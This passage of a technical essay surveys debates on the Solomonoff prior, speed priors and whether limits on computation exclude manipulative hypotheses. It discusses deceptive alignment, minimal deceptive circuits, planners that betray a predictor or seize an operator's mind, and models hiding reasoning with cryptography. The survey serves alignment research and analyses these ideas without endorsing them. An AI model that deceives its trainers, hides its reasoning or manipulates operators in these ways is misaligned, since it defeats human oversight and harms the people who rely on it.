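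A diagonal sequence, in which each bit is the one the predictor gives the lower probability (0 if they are tied), can be very simple. The smallest context tree predicts only from its counts of zeros and ones. Its probability for a 1 starts at 0.5, so the first bit is 0. The probability then falls to 0.25, so the next bit is 1, which brings it back to 0.5. The sequence continues as 010101…, which a tree that conditions on the previous bit would learn almost at once. Adding that tree to the class fixes this failure, but the enlarged mixture has its own diagonal sequence.

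For the cut-off mixture, the diagonal program contains the numbers $L$ and $T$, instructions for running and weighing all the admitted programs, and a final step that reverses the prediction. It is only slightly longer than a description of the agent. Raising $L$ from a thousand to a million adds only about 10 bits, so a generous length limit admits the program. The time limit excludes it, because printing one bit takes slightly more computation than the agent itself does, about $2^{L+1} \cdot T$ steps, and the agent allows each hypothesis only $T$.

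No faster program in the class could print the same sequence as this short program, or predict it much better than a fair coin would. The mixture loses at least $n$ bits on the first $n$ symbols, and its loss never exceeds that of any program in the class by more than $L$ bits, so every program in the class must lose at least $n - L$ bits. With $L = 40$, the best of them loses at least 999,960 bits on a million symbols, compared with a million for a fair coin.

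An agent cannot avoid the problem by using an incomputable ideal and refining the estimates for as long as seems necessary because, as Sterkenburg points out, it must then decide when to stop. If a computable rule determines when it stops, the whole procedure is computable and has a diagonal sequence. Otherwise, no machine can carry out the procedure.

Neth argues that two defenses of the Solomonoff prior conflict. Its defenders respond to the objection that it depends on an arbitrary universal computer by showing that different versions almost surely converge as data accumulate. They respond to the objection that it is incomputable by pointing to computable approximations. But two computable approximations need not converge, because each gives probability zero to some computable sequence that the other may consider possible. On the sequence 010101…, an agent that considers alternation becomes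 sure that it will continue forever, while the agent with the smallest tree remains sure that it won't. A designer could require all approximations to exclude the same sequences, but this would be a substantive assumption about the world, which the Solomonoff prior was meant to avoid.

An agent could meet its diagonal sequence in a guessing game, where an opponent gains by computing the agent's predictions and doing the opposite. The opponent needs only the agent's code and slightly more computing time than the agent uses. There is no reason to expect a natural process to behave this way.

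### Agents that must predict each other

The time limit excludes any hypothesis that simulates the agent itself or an equal step by step, whether the equal is cooperative or hostile. If $L$ is 40 and $T$ is a million, the agent takes about $2 \times 10^{18}$ steps per cycle, so a hypothesis that runs an exact copy of it exceeds the limit by a factor of two trillion. Raising $T$ doesn't help, because the agent's own running time rises in proportion. The agent can still hold a crude model of an equal, and the near-miss bound shows that this may be enough if the other agent's behaviour is fairly regular. It will not be enough if the other agent reacts to the predictions.

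In game theory, a player's beliefs contain a grain of truth if they give some weight to what the other players actually do. This requirement is hard to meet even without time limits. For example, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. Suppose each player assumes that the other is a coin with a fixed bias, estimates the bias from past rounds and picks the best reply. Both players then follow a definite rule that depends on the history, but neither considers such rules possible. If the designer adds these rules to both classes, each player will work out replies to them, and those replies follow a more complicated rule that is again outside the class. The designer needs a class that contains the best replies to mixtures of its own members. AIXI's class does not meet this condition because it includes only computable environments,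 and an environment with another AIXI in it isn't computable.

Leike solves the problem with a reflective oracle, which AIQI's guarantee also relies on. The oracle answers whether a program, which may itself consult the oracle, prints a 1 with a probability above some threshold. It says yes if the probability is above the threshold and no if it is below, and it may answer at random if the probability is exactly at the threshold. Allowing random answers avoids the contradiction in the diagonal argument. A program could ask the oracle whether it will print a 1 with a probability above one half, then print a 0 if the answer is yes and a 1 if it is no. Either answer would be false if the oracle always gave it. But if the oracle says yes half the time, the program prints a 1 half the time, which is exactly at the threshold, so the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

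With this device, a mixture over all programs that can consult the oracle is itself such a program, and so are agents that plan with the mixture. Leike proves that agents in this class can learn to play almost as well as possible against one another in any unknown computable environment, so that eventually no agent could gain more than a small margin by changing its strategy alone. The agents in his theorem use Thompson sampling, which means they draw one hypothesis at random according to the posterior weights, act for a while as if it were true, and then draw again.

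This solution is for ideal agents. Leike shows that some reflective oracle is limit computable, but an agent that has to act by a deadline must use a computable approximation, and the diagonal argument applies to that approximation.

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) use reflective oracles for an agent whose hypotheses describe whole universes that contain the agent, so it predicts its own actions along with its percepts. AIXI's hypotheses assign no probabilities to actions, so they cannot represent an agent's own choice as evidence about what a similar agent will choose.

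The difference shows in the prisoner's dilemma played against a copy of oneself. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. An agent that treats its own choice as no evidence about the copy's will defect, because defecting scores more whatever the copy does. An agent that believes the copy is 90 per cent likely to make the same choice as itself expects 2.7 points from cooperating and 1.4 from defecting, so it cooperates.

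Meulemans and colleagues also prove that a simplicity prior favours such correlations. A universe with two similar agents takes fewer bits to describe than one with two unrelated agents, because one description can cover both similar agents. Their class contains all computable universes and satisfies the grain-of-truth condition, but their convergence theorem establishes only that each agent ends up acting well by its own beliefs about the universe, which can still be wrong about actions that nobody takes.

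### Leaving out the laws of physics

A time limit probably excludes our own universe too. The exchange between Bushnaq and Gillen under *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* began with the remark that the universe is "insanely compute inefficient". The standard way to simulate 300 interacting quantum particles with two states each, for example, has to track $2^{300}$ numbers, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$. The laws of physics may be short enough for the length limit, but no agent could run them forward to predict a thermometer reading. (What kind of program would take their place matters a great deal for manipulation.)

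Bushnaq replied that he only wants a computable predictor that works well. He argued that scientists don't run the universe forward either, and that outside particle physics, most of science consists of finding better approximations that make predictions easy to compute. Gillen objected that we judge the theory itself, not the complexity of all the approximations people use with it. The theory of evolution can be read as a set of statements about a simulation that nobody could run, and biologists compare it with its rivals without adding up the length of the approximations they use.

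For prediction alone, the near-miss bound supports Bushnaq. If an agent uses an approximation with a small error per step, its loss is the approximation's length plus an amount that grows slowly, and it can switch to a better approximation. But Gillen has identified a real disadvantage. Suppose a theory takes 200 bits and thirty useful approximations to it take 100 bits each. An agent that can run the theory loses 200 bits. An agent that can't run it, and has no easy way to derive the approximations, loses up to 3,000 bits learning all thirty. The loss is greater in a thirty-first situation, where the theory already makes a prediction but none of the approximations do. The agent then has to learn from experience again, which is a problem if the situation allows only one attempt.

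### Smaller classes can restore guarantees

The full class of computable environments contains the true environment far more often than any restricted class, but this isn't enough to make a Bayesian agent act well. Leike and Hutter (2015) show this in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. For example, an agent might earn a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and a policy might get only every third bit right. Under a dogmatic prior built around that policy, the agent sticks to it and earns a third of the possible reward, less than it would earn by guessing.

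They also construct an "indifference prior" for an agent with a lifetime of $m$ steps. Every program begins with $m$ bits that specify which of the agent's actions to reverse before the environment receives them. All reversal patterns have equal weight, so on average no action makes any difference, and every policy is optimal. The universal computer that defines this prior is unnatural, since it has no programs of $m$ bits or fewer, but there is no agreed definition of a natural one.

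Every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. The proof doesn't depend on a strange prior. For any two different policies, there is a simple environment that leads to the first point where they differ, then gives full reward forever to an agent that follows the first policy and nothing to one that follows the second. So no other policy can do at least as well as the first everywhere, even if the first policy is to do nothing. These environments need only finite memory, so a memory limit that still allows them doesn't make Pareto optimality more informative.

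Both the dogmatic prior and the protective environments rely on traps, situations from which the agent can never recover. Leike and Hutter note that Bayesian agents learn to act optimally in a class without traps, the ergodic Markov decision processes. In a Markov decision process, the next percept depends only on the current one and the agent's action. The process is ergodic if the agent can get from any state to any other. Hutter proved this result in 2005 for agents that look further and further ahead as they get older.

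A choice between two slot machines shows why both conditions matter. Machine A always pays 0.5. Machine B either always pays 1 or always pays 0, and the agent gives only a 1 per cent chance to the better case. Trying B once gives up 0.49 on average compared with playing A. If B pays 1, the agent gains an extra 0.5 on each later step, so the expected gain over a horizon of $h$ steps is $0.005(h-1)$. Trying B is therefore worthwhile once the horizon exceeds 99 steps. An agent that always looks only 10 steps ahead never tries B, while an agent with a growing horizon eventually does, however low its prior for the better case.

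If B can be a trap, a growing horizon no longer helps. Suppose the agent's prior gives a 1 per cent probability that pulling B once leads to full reward forever, and a 99 per cent probability that it leads to zero reward forever. The agent then compares $0.5h$ for A with $0.01h$ for B, so it chooses A for every $h$ and never gets any evidence that could correct its prior.

Excluding traps from the class makes good behaviour provable, but only in worlds that have no traps. If the agent's world has a cliff, every hypothesis in the class still implies that the agent can climb back up after a fall, so it will eventually try going over the edge.

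Another option is to keep a broad class and change how the agent explores. Leike proves that in any countable class that contains the true environment, Thompson sampling eventually does as well as the best policy from the agent's current situation. If the environment also lets the agent recover from mistakes, the average reward it loses per step goes to zero. Without that assumption, the guarantee is much weaker, because an agent that has made an irreversible mistake can still meet it by doing as well as possible from there. Leike and Hutter describe the same weakness in BayesExp, a Bayesian agent with extra exploration and a similar guarantee, which takes exploratory actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

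### Being almost right about the prior

A designer may try to approximate the whole Solomonoff prior instead of choosing a class. In 2024, Grau-Moya and colleagues proposed doing this by training neural networks on the output of random programs. In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) ask how well such a predictor performs if it falls slightly short of the ideal after training. They assume that its divergence from the Solomonoff mixture $\xi$ is at most a small number $\eta$, which means that its total loss on sequences drawn from $\xi$ is at most $\eta$ bits more than that of $\xi$. They measure its error in a particular environment $\mu$ by the squared differences between predicted and true probabilities, summed over all steps.

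For the exact mixture, this total is at most proportional to $K(\mu)$, the length of the shortest program for the environment. For the approximate predictor, the bound is, up to a constant factor,

$$K(\mu) + \eta \cdot 2^{K(\mu)}.$$

Li and Teng show that, for any $\eta$, infinitely many environments have an approximate predictor that does as badly as the exponential term allows, so the term is not a weakness of the proof.

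The construction makes a perfect predictor fail after a string that is improbable under $\xi$, where errors add little to the divergence. For example, an environment might print one fixed sequence that begins with a string of probability only $2^{-20}$ under $\xi$. After that string, the construction replaces the predictor's next $N$ predictions along the sequence with coin flips. Each replacement adds at most $2^{-20}$ bits to the divergence, because a sequence drawn from $\xi$ rarely begins with that string. With $\eta = 0.01$, the limit on the divergence allows 10,485 replacements. The string always occurs in the chosen environment, so the agent makes all 10,485 bad predictions, for a total squared error of more than 5,200. If the environment's weight is also about $2^{-20}$, the exact mixture's total would be at most 14.

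Li and Teng prove, however, that the approximation adds at most $\eta \ln 2$, or 0.007 in the example, to the total error averaged over environments, weighted by the prior. A test on random programs would therefore hardly detect the damage. Their theorem concerns the worst possible approximation, which training won't necessarily produce. But a designer who knows only the average score can't rule out that the approximation is this bad in the one environment where the agent will work.

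The diagonal argument also limits how long any real predictor can satisfy the assumption that its divergence from $\xi$ is at most $\eta$. The predictor's diagonal sequence has some positive weight $w$ under $\xi$, and the predictor loses at least one bit per step on it. The divergence therefore grows by at least about $w$ bits per step and eventually exceeds any fixed $\eta$. For a diagonal program of a thousand bits, this contribution is negligible over any realistic lifetime, so the assumption can still be reasonable for a fixed number of steps.

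Li and Teng propose training more on the environments that matter, which requires the designer to know in advance which ones those are. If a family of environments has only a thousandth of the prior weight, the bound on the extra error within that family is on the order of $\log_2 1000 + 1000\eta$, or about 20 when $\eta$ is 0.01. Giving the family a tenth of the training data lowers this to about 3.4, if training still reaches the same $\eta$.

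## Whether limits on computation keep manipulative hypotheses out

A time limit that excludes a full simulation of physics also excludes simulations of the host universes from which planners might manipulate the agent, because both are short programs that run for an enormous number of steps. So a restriction chosen to save computation might also make the agent safer. But the agent then has to use some other program to make predictions, and that program could have aims of its own.

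### Short programs that run too long

A limit of a million steps per cycle makes it hard for a program to simulate a universe whose inhabitants evolve and learn to reproduce the agent's observations. If updating one cell of the Game of Life took a single step, a program could update a grid of a thousand by a thousand cells once per cycle. After a million cycles it would have run that grid for a million generations, and there is no reason to think that planners could evolve in so little space and time. Programs that simulate such planners contribute nothing to any approximation of the Solomonoff prior that our computers could run, because none of them gets as far as printing what its inhabitants want. Only a predictor in a world with vastly more computing power would be exposed to them.

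A speed prior penalises both the host universe and the direct simulation of the agent's world, so only the ratio of their running times matters. Suppose the host takes a billion times as many steps because it runs its own physics and simulates ours as well. $S_{Kt}$ adds one bit of penalty per doubling of running time, so the host's penalty would be 30 bits larger. A host 10 bits shorter than the direct simulation would then be 20 bits worse overall, but one 50 bits shorter would still be 20 bits better. A penalty for every step, like the one in the early versions of BoMAI, would be far harsher, and a factor of a billion would probably rule out the host whatever its length.

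### Planners who cannot compute what they influence

In *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist doubts that the planners could succeed even against an agent with no limits on computation. Because the planners live inside a program, they can compute only what programs can compute. The Solomonoff prior is incomputable, so they can neither calculate it nor simulate anyone who does.

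This makes it unclear what the planners are looking for when they search other universes for someone who uses the Solomonoff prior. If those universes contain machines that can compute things no program can, the planners cannot simulate them. If the universes are computable, their inhabitants must be using some approximation of the prior, and the planners need to know how the planners' behaviour affects that approximation. According to nostalgebraist, people who present the argument never specify the approximation.

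One difficulty for the planners is that their simulation of the agent runs too slowly. They can influence the approximation only if it runs the program they live in, so their simulation contains a copy of their own universe, which contains a copy of the simulation, and so on. Each copy runs more slowly than the one around it, because irrelevant galaxies and other programs have to run too. If the first copy runs at a thousandth of the speed, the planners have to wait until year 10 trillion to see what the agent reads from their universe in year 10 billion, and by then it is far too late to change it. They could guess that the agent will keep reading from the same place, but to decide what to write there, they would have to forecast the agent's world over a very long period without simulating it.

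The other difficulty is that the planners expect people to use the approximation because it works well in practice. A practical method has to finish in finite time, so it must exclude or penalise slow programs. Its designer may even want to favour the fastest of the programs it can run, so that little is lost if the computation has to stop early. Such a method gives hardly any weight to a program like the one the planners live in, which simulates an entire universe before it prints anything.

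The planners can therefore influence only the Solomonoff prior, which they cannot compute, and not the fast, practical priors they can reason about. More generally, the objection is that if one candidate in a search could predict the whole search well enough to steer it, the search would be unnecessary, because one could consult that candidate instead. Manipulation needs a gap between the computing power it takes to run a predictor and the power it takes to understand the predictor well enough to control it. Nostalgebraist allows that such a gap might exist but says that proponents of the manipulation argument had not shown that it does.

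### Controlling a predictor with less computation than it uses

A commenter replied that such gaps are very common, since programs that solve the same problem can differ enormously in efficiency. Suppose a government asks ten experts for advice. One of them can guess how the government decides whom to trust, and can exploit the weaknesses of the other nine, without building a copy of the government to experiment on. Someone objected that the other experts can do the same, so this one has to be better at it. The commenter answered that this just makes it a game, which the best player will tend to win.

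On this view, a manipulative hypothesis has to predict more efficiently than the predictor that contains it, so the danger disappears only if the outer predictor is as efficient as anything it could contain. A cut-off mixture is far less efficient than that. With a length limit of 40 bits, it runs about two trillion programs for every prediction, so a single program that predicts as well as the whole mixture needs only about a two-trillionth of the computation. To manipulate the agent, the program has to predict well and recognise a moment when a false prediction would be useful, but it doesn't have to calculate the mixture.

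In a further reply, nostalgebraist questioned whether one can treat the planners as if they knew the Solomonoff prior exactly and add the errors later. That works if small errors have small effects, which isn't true in some physical problems. For example, the layer of air next to a wing is very thin, but a model that ignores it gets the flow around the wing badly wrong. The planners' approximation of the prior contains other planners with a coarser approximation, who may rely on an even coarser one, and nobody has worked out where this series leads.

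The commenter thought that coarse inner models would probably be good enough. A chess program has to model an opponent who is modeling it, and it can play well even if it treats the moves deep in its search as random. Incomputability doesn't seem essential to the problem either, since a prior over a finite set of programs that all halt could still include some that contain universes with clever inhabitants. Another participant suggested that planners might reason about typical universes without simulating any particular one. If several people each know different facts about a pyramid, a competent geometer can tell, without modeling anyone's mind, which of them could work out its volume. This participant admitted that extending the idea to other universes was speculative.

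Reflective oracles, which let programs make consistent predictions about each other, didn't settle the dispute. One commenter argued that planners that act against a prediction of themselves would get only random noise from the oracle. If they go along with its predictions, the commenter said, many outcomes are consistent and nothing determines which one the oracle picks. The reply was that narrowing the possibilities to a few consistent outcomes can still provide a lot of information. If there are $2^{100}$ possible messages and only two are consistent, the oracle has narrowed the choice by 99 bits. Neither side had a formal model, though both wanted one.

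There was more agreement about the planners' motives. nostalgebraist argued that the planners also live inside some program and want to know which, and that by corrupting the prior they would help create a world in which others deceive beings like them. If all planners reason this way, none of them will corrupt it. Another commenter found this plausible, but expected planners to hold back mainly because sensible designers would refuse to rely on an unfiltered prior.

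The objection that computation is limited seems strong against planners who simulate the agent step by step from inside a slow universe, and it gives a good reason to expect such universes to have no influence on a practical predictor. It doesn't rule out all manipulation, because fast programs do have influence under a fast prior, and some of them could plan. Manipulation also doesn't have to involve a simulated universe. A program can reason about a slow computation without running it, as an AIXItl policy can with the digits of π. A fast reasoner inside the agent might conclude that simple universes are full of simulations of the agent, and predict accordingly.

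### The advantage of a program that does science

Wei Dai raised the problem of fast planners in 2019, in the comments on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, where Cohen presented the version of BoMAI that penalized computing time. Since an exact simulation of our physics may be too slow, Dai worried that the leading hypothesis could instead be an alien superintelligence that runs efficiently on an ordinary computer and predicts the operator with its own algorithms. Dai's concern was that it would at some point make BoMAI show the operator something that takes control of his mind. Cohen awarded Dai a $120 prize for a related comment about how few bits it might take to describe simulated aliens who predict accurately.

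Christiano explained why a planner might beat an ordinary predictor. Suppose the laws of physics take $n$ bits to specify and a good fast approximation takes $N$ bits, where $N$ is much larger because of its shortcuts and special cases. A prior that favours short, fast programs penalises the approximation for all $N$ bits. A program that does science only has to learn the $n$ bits of physics from its observations, and can then derive the approximation by reasoning. If $n$ is 400, $N$ is 5,000 and the program that does science takes 300 bits to describe (all invented figures), its total penalty is about 700 bits, counting its description and early losses, compared with 5,000 for the ready-made approximation. Gillen pointed out the same disadvantage to Bushnaq, that an agent unable to run a theory has to learn each approximation separately. A program that reasons from the theory avoids this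 disadvantage, but it may also plan.

Cohen first answered that the aliens must use some method to predict, and that this method is itself a hypothesis. He thought it would be something like a speed prior, adjusted for the fact that somebody in the predicted world is using such a prior. Specifying it directly should take fewer bits than specifying a universe in which life evolves and chooses it. Dai replied that the aliens would pick out worlds that they could take over and that were worth taking over, rather than simply draw predictions from a prior. To predict a world richer than their own, they would do the equivalent of physics, chemistry, biology and neuroscience, and look for the best algorithm, however long it was. Cohen thought Dai might be more or less right, and conceded that a method with all these adjustments but without the betrayal they serve might take more bits to describe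 than one that includes the betrayal.

He relied more on speed. He was 75 per cent confident that evolving life inside a universe causes an egregious slowdown, and 97 per cent confident that running an algorithm inside a simulated world makes it at least twice as slow. These estimates matter much more if the prior penalises every computation step than they do under $S_{Kt}$.

Dai answered that the winning hypothesis need not contain evolved life, since it could be an artificial intelligence written directly as a program. Cohen replied that general systems do any particular task more slowly than a machine built for it. Christiano disagreed, because all the hypotheses already run on the same universal machine. A program could let its planners write code for that machine and then hand control to them. A memory bug in the simulated physics would be enough, and their code would then run at full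 speed. He agreed that penalising computation time would probably eliminate hypotheses containing whole alien civilisations, but doubted that it would eliminate those containing simpler scientists.

In Cohen's prior, however, each hypothesis was a separate machine with fixed rules, so planners had no common language in which to write new code. Dai suggested that a planner could have its most important routines built into the fixed rules and keep improving its methods from there. Cohen described a sliding scale between short descriptions with a lot of computational overhead, such as a universe with evolved life, and longer ones with less, such as an artificial intelligence. Each built-in routine lengthens the description. At the far end, only a prediction algorithm and the instructions for a betrayal remain, and together they are longer than the algorithm alone. The argument is convincing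 at both ends, but Dai's concern is with the middle, where Cohen said he could only argue against specific examples.

Cohen also proposed a search that involves no planner. A short program could take the exact laws of physics and look for the first fast model that approximates them to within some margin of error. Christiano objected that such a brute-force search is so slow that a speed prior gives it almost no weight. A faster search has to be clever, and he thought any reasonable description of a planner would provide a clever search, as would a petri dish in which a planner eventually evolves. He asked for an example of a search for which no planner would be both shorter and faster. Cohen had no definite example, but he observed the powerful algorithms people have found useful tend to have short descriptions.

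Neither Cohen nor Christiano could say how many bits anything takes, so they disagree about whether including an aim makes a program longer. Cohen thinks "do science" is obviously shorter than "do science, then betray the agent". Christiano expects the aims to come with the reasoner, without requiring extra bits. The planner's advantage is partly limited if its aim is a separate part of the program, because replacing that aim with "predict accurately" produces an honest rival that is longer only by the bits needed to find and overwrite that part. But if the aim is the product of simulated evolution, or is spread through the whole program, finding it might take a great many bits.

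The later, published version of BoMAI penalizes memory use instead of computation time, so this exchange doesn't apply directly to its theorem. But a compact planner might also need little memory, and the theorem excludes accurate planners of this kind by assumption.

Christiano saw one possible solution, penalizing computation so heavily that program length hardly matters. The winning program would then have every useful conclusion built in and would do no reasoning. He thought it was an interesting open question whether this would eliminate all planners.

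### Minimal circuits

One version of this question is whether minimal circuits can be deceptive. A circuit is a network of logic gates without loops, and a minimal circuit for a task is one that uses the fewest gates, and so does the least computation if computation is measured by the number of gates. Christiano had conjectured that the fastest way to solve a problem never involves deception. Hubinger (2019), in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, argues that it can involve deception.

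The argument builds on *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, in which Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) study what they call mesa-optimization, where a trained model is itself an optimiser. Such a model is deceptively aligned if it performs well during training only because that gets it selected. It may behave differently afterwards. The reason to expect minimal circuits to be safe is that a deceptive model must keep checking whether training is over. An honest model doesn't need this check, so it should be smaller.

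Hubinger's construction starts with a set $\mathcal{D}$ of tasks. Let $V_d(\pi)$ be the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ on task $d$. He assumes that the smallest circuit with an average reward of at least $B$ over these tasks works by learning, meaning that it searches for a good policy for the task it is given and then runs that policy. He also assumes that on one task, $d_{\text{bad}}$, the search finds a deceptive policy.

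Now combine the tasks into a single large one, $d^*$. The situations of $d^*$ are those of all the original tasks together, and each keeps its own actions and rewards. The agent starts in a randomly chosen task and can never move from one to another. Its expected reward in the combined task is then just the average over the original tasks:

$$V_{d^*}(\pi) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|} \sum_{d \in \mathcal{D}} V_d(\pi).$$

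The smallest circuit that reaches $B$ on $d^*$ is therefore the same learning circuit as before. Whenever it starts in $d_{\text{bad}}$, it finds and runs the deceptive policy, so $d^*$ is a single task whose minimal circuit is deceptive. Although the learning circuit is minimal, the policies it finds need not be, because it searches for whatever policy is easiest to find and nothing in the construction makes it penalise their computation.

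The smallest circuit that solves a set of tasks may store the answers instead of learning if there are few tasks. Suppose a stored solution takes 10,000 gates per task and a general learner takes 10 million. Storing solutions to 100 tasks takes only a million gates, but with more than 1,000 tasks the learner is smaller. Hubinger gives no numbers, but also expects the learner to be smaller once there are enough tasks.

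One commenter objected that if requiring minimal size removes unnecessary deception, it should also remove the search and replace it with the result. The fastest program might work out which task it faces and then apply a policy written for that task. Hubinger gave the example of finding the lowest point of an arbitrary convex (bowl-shaped) function, where following the slope downhill seems hard to beat and a table of answers would be hopeless. The commenter conceded that a table would do worse on an unlimited set of inputs, but still expected good specialised heuristics to be faster than learning.

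Another commenter noted that the proof uses no property of deception. It works for any feature that a minimal circuit might have on one task in a set, and it shows that asking about a set of tasks is equivalent to asking about a single one. The mathematics is sound, but all the evidence about deception has to come from the two assumptions, that the smallest circuit learns and that its search finds something deceptive. The first seems plausible for a sufficiently varied set of tasks, but the second is close to what the sceptics already doubt.

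As Hubinger acknowledges, the circuit that learns also searches for a good policy, and the trouble comes from the policy it finds. One possible fix is to make the circuit search only for minimal circuits, which Hubinger calls "forwarding the guarantee" and leaves as an open problem. The same difficulty arises for a universal agent whose hypotheses have a time limit. A hypothesis that gets a million steps per cycle and keeps its memory between cycles can train a small model on the agent's history, and the time limit doesn't determine what kind of model it will be.

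### Speed priors and deception

In 2022, several posts about trained neural networks discussed the idea that a penalty on computation might prevent deception. They used "speed prior" for almost any such penalty, not only Schmidhuber's.

*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive*, from April, is the most optimistic of these sources. It distinguishes the number of steps a program takes on an average input from the number of gates in an equivalent circuit and from the circuit's depth, the longest chain of gates that must operate in sequence. Because training already favours simple networks, the post considers combining a penalty on steps with a preference for simplicity. It reports a disagreement with Hubinger about how such a prior would work in practice and expresses doubt about his proof about circuits.

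Limits on computation might keep manipulative hypotheses out because, as a comment under the same post sums it up, deception takes more computation than just doing the task. A deceptive program has to plan its harmful actions, check that nobody will notice, and keep its cover story consistent. The comment adds that lying seems to take extra mental effort for people too.

How much limiting computation helps depends on how heavily the prior penalises extra steps. If deception makes a program 1 per cent slower, $S_{Kt}$ adds only 0.014 bits to its penalty, and even a tenfold slowdown adds only 3.3 bits. A cut-off mixture adds no penalty unless the extra work takes the program over the limit. Suppose instead the prior adds one bit per million steps and the program takes a billion. The extra 1 per cent then adds 10 bits, which is a serious disadvantage. But the honest part of the work adds 1,000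 bits, so the prior would give more weight to any program that saves most of that time by storing up to about a thousand bits of ready-made answers.

As the penalty on computation time grows, the prior increasingly favours stored answers over rules. At the extreme, the fastest program is a lookup table of past data, which is useless for anything new. *Deception?! I ain't got time for that!* (July 2022) argues that simple functions tend to generalise well but simple programs may be more likely to be deceptive, so it may be hard to construct a prior that favours programs that generalise well and are not deceptive.

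Hubinger was more open to speed priors than his proof might suggest. In *Musings on the Speed Prior*, published in March, Hubinger (2022) allowed that some speed prior might prevent deceptive alignment. His main example is a model that answers people's questions. A "direct translator" reports what the model represents as true, while a "human imitator" gives the answers a person would give. A penalty on time may favour the translator, as do many other penalties he had considered. But none he had found works without a simplicity term as well, and the translator could be far more complex than the imitator. He therefore doesn't count speed priors as full solutions. If the translator were 500 bits longer and ten times as fast, its speed would gain it only 3.3 bits under $S_{Kt}$, which would offset very little of the extra length.

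In December, *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* reviewed this literature and proposed new ways to extend the penalty to whatever a trained model learns internally, the problem Hubinger had left open. It also suggested penalising computation while the model runs, to rule out deceptive models that hide their reasoning with cryptography. According to the review, nobody knows how well ideas about Turing machines and circuits carry over to neural networks.

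### Four hypotheses under four priors

An example with invented numbers shows how the choice of restriction can decide which program controls the agent's predictions. Four hypotheses have predicted equally well so far. One simulates the physics of the agent's world, one simulates a host universe, and two are fast predictors. One of the fast predictors has aims of its own and will eventually act on them. The last three columns give each hypothesis's penalty in bits under a time limit of $2^{60}$ steps and under the two speed priors.

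| Hypothesis | Length in bits | Base-2 log of running time | Cut-off at $2^{60}$ steps | $S_{Kt}$ | $S_{\text{Fast}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 400 | 400 | Excluded | 800 | 1,200 |
| Host universe | 390 | 430 | Excluded | 820 | 1,210 |
| Honest predictor | 700 | 40 | 700 | 740 | 1,440 |
| Predictor with aims | 690 | 40 | 690 | 730 | 1,420 |

The Solomonoff prior, which judges hypotheses by length alone, gives the host universe the most weight, about a thousand times that of physics. Under $S_{Kt}$, the host falls from 10 bits ahead of physics to 20 bits behind, as supporters of $S_{Kt}$ hope. But both universes now have less weight than the fast predictors, and the predictor with aims has about a thousand times the weight of the honest one. The time limit has the same result, so in this example both restrictions replace one manipulative hypothesis with another.

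$S_{\text{Fast}}$ favors physics because it counts length twice and so penalizes longer predictors more heavily. This result can't be used in practice, because running the physics predictor takes $2^{400}$ steps, or about $10^{120}$, and an approximation that stops after a feasible number of steps would never reach it. The result also depends on how fast physics runs. If it took more than $2^{620}$ steps, the predictor with aims would win here too, and simulating 620 quantum particles by the standard method is enough to reach that figure.

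A computer that lists programs one by one could never reach any of the four, since even 100-bit programs are too numerous to list. A mixture that stops at 40 bits is probably safe from planners because its programs are too small to contain one, but their size also keeps them from predicting much of the world. The danger applies more to systems that find long programs through a more efficient search, such as training.

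None of the numbers in the table are known even roughly. Xu's plausible range for a host universe is 10 to 1,000 bytes, or 80 to 8,000 bits, which covers every length in the table. Nobody knows how much slower a host would be than a direct simulation, or how short a fast predictor of the real world could be, with or without aims. The 10-bit difference between the two predictors is the least certain number, since even its sign is unknown. If the honest predictor took 680 bits, it would win under both $S_{Kt}$ and the time limit.

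Comparing only the shortest program of each kind may also be misleading, because a mixture adds up the weights of every program of that kind. A thousand planners with different aims, each 700 bits long, together weigh about as much as one planner of 690 bits. But they would push the agent in different directions unless the same false prediction suited most of them.

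## Excluding hypotheses by their content or acting only on agreement

An honest predictor and a predictor with aims can have the same length, speed and memory, so limits on those quantities can't always separate them. A designer could instead try to reject hypotheses for what they contain. The crudest filter, which rejects every program that simulates beings who can plan, would exclude the host universes but also any detailed and true account of the agent's own world, because that world contains people. No algorithm could apply this filter to arbitrary programs anyway, because none can decide in general what a program will do. Researchers have proposed less direct methods, most of which reduce the weight of manipulative hypotheses without excluding them.

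### Cancelling the simulators' advantage

In the argument that persuaded Wyeth, the host universe gets more weight than the truth because it needs fewer bits to locate the agent's percepts. In the comments on Cohen's 2021 post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy sketched a prior meant to cancel this advantage. Each hypothesis in her prior combines a program with a random finite automaton. The program is drawn from the Solomonoff prior, represents the laws of physics, and may be very slow. The automaton reads the program's output, moving between a fixed number of states according to a table, and serves as the bridge rule that turns physics into percepts. The probability of an automaton with $n$ states falls only slightly faster than $1/n$, so large ones are common. Kosoy argues that a simulation then gains nothing from a simpler bridge rule,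 because any hypothesis can have a complex one with little loss of probability.

The designer restricts the hypotheses once, by fixing the form they take, instead of inspecting each one. The true hypothesis cannot be excluded, because the new prior differs from the old one by at most a constant factor. But Kosoy notes that the simulators' advantage is also only a constant factor, so the details matter.

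Christiano worried about a giant universe that runs every possible computation. Its physics would take few bits to specify, and the bridge rule could then pick out the desired computation without adding any. Kosoy replied that this selection does add bits. A random automaton with $m$ states contains a particular machine of $n$ states with a probability of about $m^{-n}$, which amounts to a penalty of $n \log_2 m$ bits. In an automaton with 1,024 states, a selection rule of 100 states adds about 1,000 bits. This seems to answer Christiano, but the same formula creates a problem for the original claim, because if the true bridge rule needs ten more states than the host's, the true hypothesis falls another 100 bits behind.

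Christiano and Kosoy also disagreed about whether a nearly correct prior is good enough. Christiano listed other known faults, such as the missing anthropic update and the arbitrary programming language, and feared that planners would exploit any fault that remained. Kosoy thought most such faults were harmless. She argued that a prior biased towards some type of universe favours host universes of that type, but their inhabitants would tend to share the bias and target worlds that fit it, so they would compete less strongly with the true hypothesis in other worlds. She did not claim to have the right prior, and thought that specifying it fully would take us most of the way to artificial general intelligence.

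### Letting people judge the hypotheses

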